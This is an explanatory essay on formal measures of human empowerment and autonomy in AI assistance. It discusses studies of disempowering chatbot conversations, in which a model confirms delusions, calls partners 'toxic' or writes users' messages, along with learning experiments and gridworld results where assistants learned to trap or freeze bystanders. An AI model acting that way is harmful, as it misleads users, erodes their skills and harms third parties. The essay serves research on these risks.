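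Procedural accounts of autonomy are concerned with how someone reached a decision, particularly whether they could reflect on it critically. Substantive accounts add a requirement, which may concern what the person decides or how they regard themselves. On some of these accounts, for example, people who have no trust in their own judgement lack autonomy however carefully they reason.

Suppose Maya has two friends. One tells her that the heating has broken and asks what she feels like doing. The other also tells her about the heating, but adds that she always makes bad decisions and should leave this one to him. She goes to the kitchen in both cases. On a procedural account, the two friends might differ little that night, if she still weighed the news about the heating for herself. On a substantive account that requires self-trust, the second friend's behaviour would be objectionable even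 though what he said about the heating was true. None of the formal measures could distinguish the two friends, because Maya has the same options and makes the same choice in both cases.

A formal measure might capture part of the procedural idea by quantifying how much a person's choice depends on the facts. Suppose the heating breaks on half of all nights. An honest robot tells Maya when this happens, so she sleeps in the bedroom on warm nights and in the kitchen on cold ones. Her choice then carries 1 bit of information about the heating. If the robot always says the heating has broken, she always sleeps in the kitchen, and her choice carries 0 bits.

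This measure distinguishes honest advice from that particular lie. A robot that always said the opposite of the truth would still score 1 bit, so the measure would also have to record whether she ended up somewhere warm. Somebody would also have to decide which facts should matter to her. The friend who belittles her would score as well as the friend who doesn't, because his information is accurate.

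### Disempowerment in real conversations

Language models advise many people, so there is now some evidence about this kind of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs two of the four authors. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that when people bring emotional matters or major life decisions to an AI, its influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

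The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, which they call distortion potential, and rated it none, mild, moderate or severe.

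Reality distortion potential is severe when, for instance, the model confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when a user systematically hands moral judgement over to the model, and action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

A small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. A separate tool grouped the conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading individual users' messages.

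Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news summary, puts action distortion at one in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

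The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%, and found none for value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

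The figures could also be too high, because when the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a very small share of false alarms could account for much of the total. This is possible even though the model's ratings were generally close to human ones, with more than 95% within one level. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. They also looked at each conversation in isolation, and only at conversations from one company's product.

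The patterns are easier to interpret than the rates. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner or a date. The model supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and users appeared to send these with few or no changes. In another group, users regretted sending messages that the model had drafted or coached, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Elsewhere the model called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, or agreed that family members and intelligence services were conspiring against a user.

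An observational study can't establish that the model caused any of this. For evidence of causation, Sharma and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that the opinions in people's texts shifted when they wrote with an opinionated language model.

The formal measures may not register these patterns. A user who copies out a ready-made message could have written a different one, so their empowerment does not fall by these measures. It may well rise, because the model can produce messages on request that the user could not have written alone.

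Effective empowerment reflects complete delegation. ESR's score takes the assistant's action as given, so if a user always sends whatever the model drafts, the draft determines what they do and their own contribution is 0 bits. But a user who knew exactly what to say and said it could also score 0 bits.

The training method that Ellis and colleagues devised for coding assistants might do better here. It teaches a model to stop where the next words become hard to predict. In a message ending a relationship, that is likely to be where the writer has something to decide. The method would protect the writer's decisions less as the model learned to predict the user, and it would frustrate users who had asked for the whole script.

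Delusions pose a different problem. Someone who comes to believe that the neighbours are spying on them has the same options as before, so their empowerment is unchanged. Their effective empowerment could even increase, because acting on the delusion can have large effects that an assistant might not have predicted. Some users in the study ended relationships or moved because of their new beliefs.

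Goal-attainment power could reflect the harm, because someone with such a delusion would do badly if they tried to keep a friend or get on with the neighbours. But the assistant's model of the user would have to include the belief and treat it as false, which would be hard for an assistant that had just confirmed the conspiracy.

None of the measures captures what users lose when they let the model decide who is right and wrong. Effective empowerment falls if the model's verdict makes their next step predictable, but it would fall by the same amount if they had reached that verdict themselves after a month of thought. Goal-attainment power doesn't depend on which goal a person holds or how they came to hold it.

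Much of the mismatch comes from how Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment, which they say "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates their position, they have suffered a loss, but a measure of capacity excludes it by design because they could still have written a comment that said what they meant.

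Conversely, on their definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values can be fully empowered within it, although someone locked in a bare cell has hardly any empowerment in bits. Sharma and colleagues cite Prunkl's (2024) distinction between autonomy as authenticity, which means pursuing goals that are truly one's own, and autonomy as agency, which means being able to pursue goals and influence the world. The formal measures deal with agency. The person with the misleading draft and the prisoner show that someone can have either kind of autonomy without the other.

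Directing someone is sometimes acceptable. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and Sharma and colleagues think the user's immediate safety should come before empowerment in these cases. They also don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice loses nothing if they would want the treatment on reflection.

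Users may not object at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret, were rated well below average. Those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs were rated above average, as it is harder for people to object to a belief they still hold than to a message they wish they hadn't sent.

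This matters for training because developers often use people's ratings to build a preference model, a program that scores possible replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so the model neither reproduced nor corrected users' apparent taste for them.

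They therefore call for preference models that explicitly account for empowerment. Neither formal measure would be enough on its own. Adding channel capacity would not penalize a model for supplying scripts to people who ask for them, and adding effective empowerment would reward it for unsettling people who had already decided what to say.

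## Caregiving and the growth of a person's own capacities

A language model that drafts someone's messages expands what they can say while they use it, but may not make them better at writing. A teacher who spent the same hours with them would want them to be able to write without help by the end. Some feminist theorists treat the kind of help that teachers and parents give as a form of power in its own right.

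### Power that builds up other people

Jean Baker Miller, a psychiatrist, defined power as "the capacity to produce a change", which includes both pushing someone and teaching them. She objected to the usual view of power as domination. In 1992 she wrote that women may want to be powerful in ways that also increase other people's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with the philosopher Virginia Held, who took mothering as her starting point. Held argued that a mothering person's power to foster growth differs in kind from the power of "a stronger sword or a dominant will".

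In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), Sara Ruddick treated mothering as a practice that men as well as women can take up. It must meet three demands: keeping the child alive, helping the child grow, and raising someone whom society will accept. These demands often conflict. A toddler halfway up a climbing frame is learning but might break an arm, so the parent has to decide how much higher to let her go.

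Thomas Wartenberg uses the term "transformative power" for the power a parent or teacher uses to develop another person's abilities. He classifies it as a type of power-over because the parent or teacher constrains the other person, for example by setting a bedtime or requiring an hour of scales. Unlike domination, it aims to increase the other person's abilities until the constraint is no longer necessary. Most feminists who write about this kind of power reject his classification. They define it as an ability and offer it as an alternative to power-over. Both descriptions fit a piano teacher, who makes a pupil more able partly by overruling what the pupil feels like playing.

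Caregivers who overrule someone for the sake of that person's growth can end up controlling them. The caregiver has the power to decide what counts as growth and when there has been enough, because the other person supposedly can't yet judge. Parents who still manage a nineteen-year-old's bank account may sincerely believe she isn't ready.

Training can also build ability and obedience together. Michel Foucault described how eighteenth-century schools and factories used strict timetables and surveillance to make people's bodies docile. Susan Bordo applied his analysis to dieting and exercise, which can train women to meet cultural demands while giving them a feeling of control. But she also noticed that the muscles a woman builds to look fashionable may give her the confidence to assert herself at work.

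Mothering is only a partial model for other relationships. Sarah Lucia Hoagland, who defined power as an ability to choose and engage that comes from within, objected to basing an ethics of care on mothering because the relationship is unequal and most of the care goes one way. Adults who use an assistant already have their own aims and haven't agreed to let it act as a parent. The incentives also differ, since most parents want their children to leave home eventually, while a company that sells an assistant by subscription loses a customer whenever someone learns to do without it.

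### A parent and eight piano keys

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced ESR, compares its assistant to a good parent, who empowers a child to make decisions that matter and to flourish, and doesn't dictate the best outcome. The comparison fits an assistant that clears a hallway without choosing where the person goes. But parents also teach children to do things they couldn't do before, and measuring empowerment in bits can miss this teaching entirely.

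Suppose a novice and an expert each play three notes on a keyboard with eight keys. (This example and the calculations based on it are not from the literature.) There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible melodies, and the final state records which one the person played. Both people have log₂ 512 = 9 bits of empowerment. The novice doesn't know which keys make which tune, but she can press any of them, and the formula assumes the best possible use of the keys. A year of lessons would therefore add nothing to her empowerment. A ninth key would add about half a bit, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would buy her the key rather than the lessons.

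The lessons do increase goal-attainment power, because this measure uses a model of what people actually do when they pursue a goal. If the goals are the 512 melodies and there is no discounting, a novice who can reliably play two melodies and always fails at the rest has 1 bit of power, while the expert has 9 bits.

Gradual progress also increases a pupil's power. Suppose she gets each note right with probability p, whichever melody she attempts. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested ζ of 2, her power is 9 + 6 log₂ p bits, which is 3 bits at 50% accuracy and about 8.1 bits at 90%.

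A defender of the original measure could answer that skill is part of the channel. The action is then the intention to play a note, and the pupil's fingers are part of the world that responds. If half her attempts land at random on one of the other seven keys, she has about 1.8 bits over three notes, and lessons that steady her hand can raise this to 9 bits.

That reply works when a pupil's hands are unsteady, but not when she doesn't know which key to press. A pupil who always plays one key too far to the right, and hits the first key when she means the last, never plays the tune she intends. Her empowerment before her first lesson is still 9 bits because each choice produces a different result, as it did when the drinks machine was wired backwards.

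Effective empowerment is based on what people actually play. To keep the comparison simple, the table treats each melody as a single decision.

| Person at the keyboard | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler who presses keys at random | 9 bits | 9 bits | −9 bits |
| Novice who alternates between two melodies | 9 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expert who plays all 512 equally often | 9 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits |
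| Expert who rehearses one melody for a competition | 9 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |

Effective empowerment distinguishes the novice from the versatile expert but gives the toddler the same score as the expert. Teaching the toddler two tunes, which she then plays happily all week, would lower her score by 8 bits. She ranks lowest on goal-attainment power because she has only a one in 512 chance of playing whichever melody she wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest interpreting such a score to mean that the person is powerless and nature is all-powerful.

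Looking further ahead helps effective empowerment in one respect. ESR's formal setup lets the person's policy change along with the assistant's, so an assistant could earn reward later for what the person learns now. Suppose a pupil takes ten sessions of lessons, during which she only copies her teacher and scores 0 bits. Afterwards she plays all 512 melodies equally often, whereas without lessons she would have kept alternating between two.

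With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is about 31 bits with lessons and 10 without. With γ at 0.7, it is less than 1 bit with lessons and 3.3 without. The assistant has a reason to teach only if γ is above about 0.80, or about 0.98 if learning takes a hundred sessions. A longer horizon doesn't help the original measure in this case, because that measure already counts every tune an expert could play as available to the novice on her first day.

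Patience isn't enough, however, if the assistant can instead play any melody the pupil asks for. She would have 9 bits on all three measures from the first session, provided she asked for every melody equally often. With γ at 0.9, her total would be 90 bits, almost three times the total from lessons. A higher γ narrows the gap proportionally but never closes it, because a taught pupil can at best reach, ten sessions late, what a pupil whose assistant plays for her has from the start.

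### Taking the assistant away

The taught pupil is better off only when she is alone with the keyboard. One could therefore run a withdrawal test, which compares what a person can do without the assistant before and after a period of help:

withdrawal gain = unaided power after − unaided power before

"Power" here has to be a measure that depends on skill, such as goal-attainment power. The pupil whose assistant plays on request has 1 bit of power when alone, both before and afterwards, so her gain is zero. The pupil who is taught gains 8 bits. An expert who relied on requests for years and forgot all but two tunes would lose 8 bits. With the original measure, all three changes would be zero.

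People also learn and forget for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the test needs a comparison with similar people who spent the same time without it. Suppose an assistant takes a pupil from two melodies to eight, a gain of 2 bits. If she would have reached 32 melodies on her own in the same months, a gain of 4 bits, the assistant has held her back.

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, but they present this as an intuition and don't prove it. A robot that can play a tune for someone may have no reason to teach them to play it. To counter dependence on the robot, they propose making it assume that at every step it might break down and do nothing from then on. In a harsher version, the robot plans for a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and work to minimize people's power.

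The breakdown assumption can reverse the result in the keyboard example. With γ set to 0.99 and discounted bits added up as before, playing on request is worth 900 bits and ten sessions of lessons 814 if the robot never fails. If it has a 1% chance of failing for good before each new session, playing on request is worth 502 bits and lessons 752, because what the pupil has learned outlasts the robot. Heitzig and Potham's formula adds up power differently and penalizes periods when people have little of it. With its three aversion parameters (ξ, η and ρ) set to 1, it ranks the two approaches the same way in both cases.

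However, the robot's behavior depends on the failure rate its designer chooses. In this example, playing on request becomes the better option again at any rate below roughly one in 700. A designer who wanted the robot to teach might have to set the rate higher than the robot's actual chance of breaking down.

### Learning with and without AI help

Some experiments come close to a withdrawal test because they measure how people perform once the AI is gone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied mathematics lessons at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Their four ninety-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

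Students first worked through practice problems. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, which resembled the ordinary ChatGPT interface and ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took a test without AI.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than the group without AI, and that students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the later test, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the group without AI. The GPT Tutor group only matched the group without AI, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out.

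Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted version as a crutch. The GPT Tutor result is at least as important for designers of assistants. Its hints more than doubled students' performance while they had the assistant but did not measurably improve their performance without it. A developer who looked only at the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students had learned.

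In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up exercise without AI, they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full, correct code for both tasks.

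Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a web search or an AI query. They were mainly interested in the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. Every withdrawal test requires a similar choice about which abilities a person should keep when the assistant is gone.

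The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster on average either. Some asked the AI as many as 15 questions or spent more than 30% of the available time writing them. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group's behaviour into six patterns.

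| How participants used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions and gradually handed over the coding | 22 minutes | 35% |
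| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than people who handed everything to it, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. But each group had only a few people, and they chose their own way of working. Engineers who ask for explanations may be more curious, and might have done better with any assistant or none.

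*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) used a design even closer to the withdrawal test. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated how well they would do alone. Participants who worked harder on the puzzles by themselves gained more ability.

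The experiment controlled the price of help, but participants still decided whether to ask. People who were struggling may have asked more, so their later results don't by themselves prove that asking caused the harm. Wu and colleagues address this with a statistical model that estimates each person's initial ability separately from later changes in it.

Help may also affect whether people keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast current AI systems with a mentor, who tracks a person's progress and puts their growth ahead of immediate results. This mentor has much in common with Held's mothering person. If someone gives up sooner after using an AI, a withdrawal test will show a loss even if they still know everything they knew before.

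Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. In the March 2026 draft, access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there after a week. It was concentrated among middling students, and arose partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

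This result is compatible with the losses in Turkey, where students could get the AI to do the work that was supposed to teach them mathematics. In the essay experiment, AI reduced the time spent writing and left students more time to learn about the topic, and the tests measured what they had learned about it. A later test of writing an essay without AI might have had a different result.

Written hints can also help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to study mathematics with ChatGPT's hints, a human tutor's hints or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant. The researchers had prepared the hints as part of the lesson, so participants could not ask ChatGPT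 to solve the whole problem.

The experiments give reason to worry about assistants that do the work a person is trying to learn, and much less reason to worry about AI help in general. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such experiments and finds that AI often raises immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or lower, though the effects vary widely with the design of the interaction. It criticizes existing data on AI use for mostly recording how workers apply skills they already have, and rarely whether they are forming new ones. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

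Training an assistant runs into the same difficulty, because ESR learns from records of what people do while the assistant is present, and those records may look identical whether or not a person is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about programmers, who can produce the same work with AI whether they use it to practise or to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice site that enforces no limit on AI, and linked them to the rosters of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it to replace practice. The study is observational, so it can't rule out other differences between the two groups.

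Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and the Turkish students and the engineers used models less capable than current ones. A more capable assistant makes it easier to hand over the work but might also explain it better. None of the experiments measured how years of reliance would affect someone's abilities, or whether people would quickly recover them after a month without the assistant.

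### When the need for help will not end

A withdrawal test does not count anything a person can do only with the assistant. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. If these self-reports are accurate, the developers gained a real ability. Taking away the AI would remove much of it, just as taking away someone's glasses removes their ability to read a road sign, but few people would say that the glasses had therefore failed to empower the wearer.

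The omission is more serious for people who will always need help. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay wrote about her daughter Sesha, who has severe intellectual disabilities and depends on others for her daily care. Kittay argued that dependence is a normal part of human life, since everyone begins as an infant and many people become ill or frail. A theory of justice that starts from independent adults leaves out those who need care and those who provide it. People who exercise transformative power aim to make it unnecessary. Sesha's carers can help her develop, but they can't aim for a day when she no longer needs them, so transformative power doesn't describe good care for her.

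In the earlier example, Ana has 2 bits with her robotic wheelchair and 0 without it. Both figures will be the same next year, so her withdrawal gain is zero, as it would be with a useless wheelchair.

For someone with a progressive illness, the result can be worse. Suppose a man can reach four rooms unaided this year but only two next year, whatever anyone does, and a robot makes sure he can always reach all four. His withdrawal gain is −1 bit. A comparison with similar people who had no robot would show that the robot didn't cause the decline, but it still wouldn't count the robot's help in keeping all four rooms within his reach. Running the experiment would also often be wrong, because it would take help away from people who need it.

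An assistant that maximized the withdrawal gain could be cruel. It would have a reason to concentrate on people who learn fast and to withhold help from everyone else to try to get them to improve. It might make a man with arthritis spend an hour each morning practising buttons when he would rather let the robot dress him in five minutes and go out. Disabled activists in the independent living movement have long argued that independence means being in charge of the help one receives, not managing without it. By that standard, the man is more independent if he can tell the robot to do the buttons.

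The test is therefore most useful for skills that a person wants and is able to learn. When the need is permanent, a better test would remove one provider and leave the person free to get the same help elsewhere. If another company could supply Ana with an equivalent wheelchair the next day, she would soon have her 2 bits back. If only one company made such wheelchairs, she would have 0 bits, and her dependence on that company would be close to what Pettit calls domination.

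Under Heitzig and Potham's breakdown assumption, a robot expects to fail one day, so it would have a reason to make sure that a neighbour or a second carer knows the routine, even if the person it serves could never learn to manage alone. Kittay would add that the carer needs support too. She named this principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

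We can know that help will continue without knowing whether it is good. Kittay wrote about Sesha's capacity for joy and love, which has little to do with how many outcomes she can bring about. A woman might love music but have no way to ask for it or to make it stop. A carer who sang to her every evening would get the same score on all of these measures as one who left her alone in a clean, silent room.

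## When one person's gain is another's loss

A robot that clears boxes from a hallway for one person may stack them outside somebody else's door. AvE and ESR both reward an assistant for the empowerment of one person, its user, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise analyse one robot and one human. A bystander, like a piece of furniture, affects such an objective only by changing what the user's actions lead to.

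Suppose Maya shares a flat with Leo. (This example and later ones about them are not from the literature.) Each has four rooms to choose from, but heavy boxes block two of Maya's, so she has 1 bit of empowerment and Leo has 2. If her robot pushes the boxes against Leo's door while he is inside, Maya has 2 bits and Leo has 0. A robot that maximizes Maya's empowerment would do this to gain her one extra bit, however much empowerment Leo lost.

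In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The assistant doesn't have to intend this effect or even know about it.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings:

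D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. If D_B is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the reference.

Earlier measures of side effects depend mostly on which states remain reachable. Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment because a state can remain reachable solely through someone else's efforts, as when a robot carries a person from room to room regardless of what the person does.

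The result depends on the choice of reference. The experiments compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, not with having no assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learns to leave the box alone because moving it never helps the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it alone counts as disempowering the bystander. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The choice of reference therefore partly settles in advance the moral question of whether a robot wrongs a stranger by leaving him trapped when it could easily free him.

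Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, both compared with the reference. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode with the same discounting. The bystander loses overall if

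η · δ_B > ε

where ε is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. For example, ten extra trade-off actions that cost at least 0.2 bits each would outweigh other gains of up to 1.5 bits.

The theorem nearly restates its own condition, which amounts to the losses being larger than the gains. The proof doesn't use the user's benefit, so the same conclusion would hold for actions that helped nobody. The theorem is more useful for identifying situations where a trade-off could arise. A narrow passage that the assistant can close makes a trade-off possible, but the bystander's loss depends on how often the assistant actually closes it.

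### Four hundred small grids

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, with boxes and walls as obstacles. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest path to a goal square, and when one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. Neither reward included the bystander.

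The assistants had four levels of capability, with 100 layouts for each. The least capable had a body and could only push boxes next to it. The next could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| Assistant's capability | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
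|---|---|---|
| Pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about five percentage points, or two for the 96% figure. The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the layouts alone can't explain that difference.

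Under the definition, any loss counts, however small, so an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed him would score about 50%, unless the researchers applied a stricter threshold. Most of the rates are near 50%, so they are better evidence that bystanders are unprotected than that assistants usually make them worse off. The 96% rate is the exception, because it does suggest that the assistant usually made the bystander worse off.

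The recorded runs show how the harm came about. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. It did this with empowerment maximization but not with goal inference. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. The assistant that could freeze people did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

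Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing him removes the noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant estimates the user's prospects by assuming that the bystander moves at random. They argue that this already accounts for his movements, so the assistant has less reason to stop them.

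This can't be the whole explanation, because allowing for an obstruction doesn't make it harmless. Suppose a user can go through a door on the left or a door on the right, and a bystander moving at random is equally likely to block either one. The user gets through half the time and has 0.5 bits of empowerment. If a robot freezes the bystander in the left doorway, the user has 1 bit, because the left door now always fails and the right door always works. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can therefore also gain by freezing people. Perhaps the bystander rarely got in the way during the three steps the estimate looks ahead.

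Two details of the setup further complicate the comparison. According to the appendix, an assistant trained to help the user reach a goal can observe that goal, so the 96% may result more from the assistant pursuing only that goal than from misjudging it. The random reference assistant could also freeze the bystander, and presumably sometimes did, which would lower the standard the trained assistants had to meet.

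The estimate of empowerment is cruder than the definition. The program tries each of a person's possible first moves equally often, has everyone else move at random throughout, and records only where the person is after three steps. This avoids giving 0 bits to people who head straight for a goal, as these simulated people do. But the assistant's moves are also random in this calculation, so the estimate reflects where the assistant has put the boxes but not what it would do next. If a robot stood ready to close a gap whenever the bystander approached, his estimated empowerment would not fall until the robot closed the gap.

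The layouts also gave the bystander more to lose than to gain. The generator placed boxes around the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The people in the grids never changed their behavior, whereas a real flatmate would complain or unplug the robot after repeated freezing. The experiments show that an assistant can learn to harm bystanders without being instructed to, but we can't infer from a five-by-five grid how often this would happen in an office.

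### Adding up everyone's empowerment

The simplest fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and reward the assistant for the total. Yang and colleagues call this "joint empowerment" and credit it to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. But that paper used the term for the capacity of all the agents' combined actions, so "summed empowerment" is a clearer name for the total.

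Yang and colleagues tested summed empowerment in a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before their goal would count. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to summed empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

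Whether that is a drawback or a correction depends on whom the assistant should serve. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user may be better aligned with the interests of society. Someone who bought the assistant to help with their own work might disagree. The weights could be changed so that the user counts for more, but there is no correct ratio. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult for a robot in a railway station.

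Adding up bits gives some priority to people with few options, since a person's options must double for each extra bit. But the sum doesn't depend on how the bits are distributed. If one person has 4 bits and another has 0, the total is the same as if both have 2.

### Giving the least powerful the most weight

Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that responds to the distribution:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h)

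Here I_h is the goal-attainment power of person h, and the sum runs over everyone. Each term represents one person's lack of power. With the parameter ξ set to 1, the term is 1 for someone with 0 bits of power and halves with every bit they gain, so most of the total comes from people with the least power. The following values are calculated from the formula.

| Power of two people | Sum | Aggregate with ξ = 1 |
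|---|---|---|
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |
| 5 bits and 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |
| 4 bits and 1 bit | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 1 |

If one person has 4 bits of power and another has 0, an extra bit raises the aggregate by about 0.04 if it goes to the first person and by about 0.92 if it goes to the second. An equal split of 4 bits also produces a higher aggregate than an unequal split of 5.

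Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The aggregate must depend only on how much power each person has, regardless of who has which amount, and it must rise whenever anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave the aggregate unchanged, and delaying everyone's goals equally must not affect the ranking.

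Several formulas would satisfy those conditions. Heitzig and Potham narrow them down by requiring one of two further axioms. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must be an improvement. Under the second, some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Either axiom fixes the terms inside the sum. A final axiom, that one person's power in two independent situations adds up, fixes the logarithm outside the sum.

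The axioms allow any value of ξ above zero, including the 1 used in the table. As ξ approaches zero, the aggregate ranks situations almost as the plain sum does, and when ξ is very large, it ranks them almost entirely by the least powerful person. If two people start with equal power, the formula implies that no gain to one can make up for a loss of 1/ξ bits or more to the other. This threshold is one bit when ξ is 1 and ten bits when ξ is 0.1.

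An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommends a value of at least 1 and uses exactly 1 to discourage a robot from taking away a person's "last binary choice". With that value, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no increase in one person's power can justify reducing the other's to zero. The paper also calculates that when people have many options, taking one from someone can be offset by giving two to a person who has equally many, or five to a person who has twice as many.

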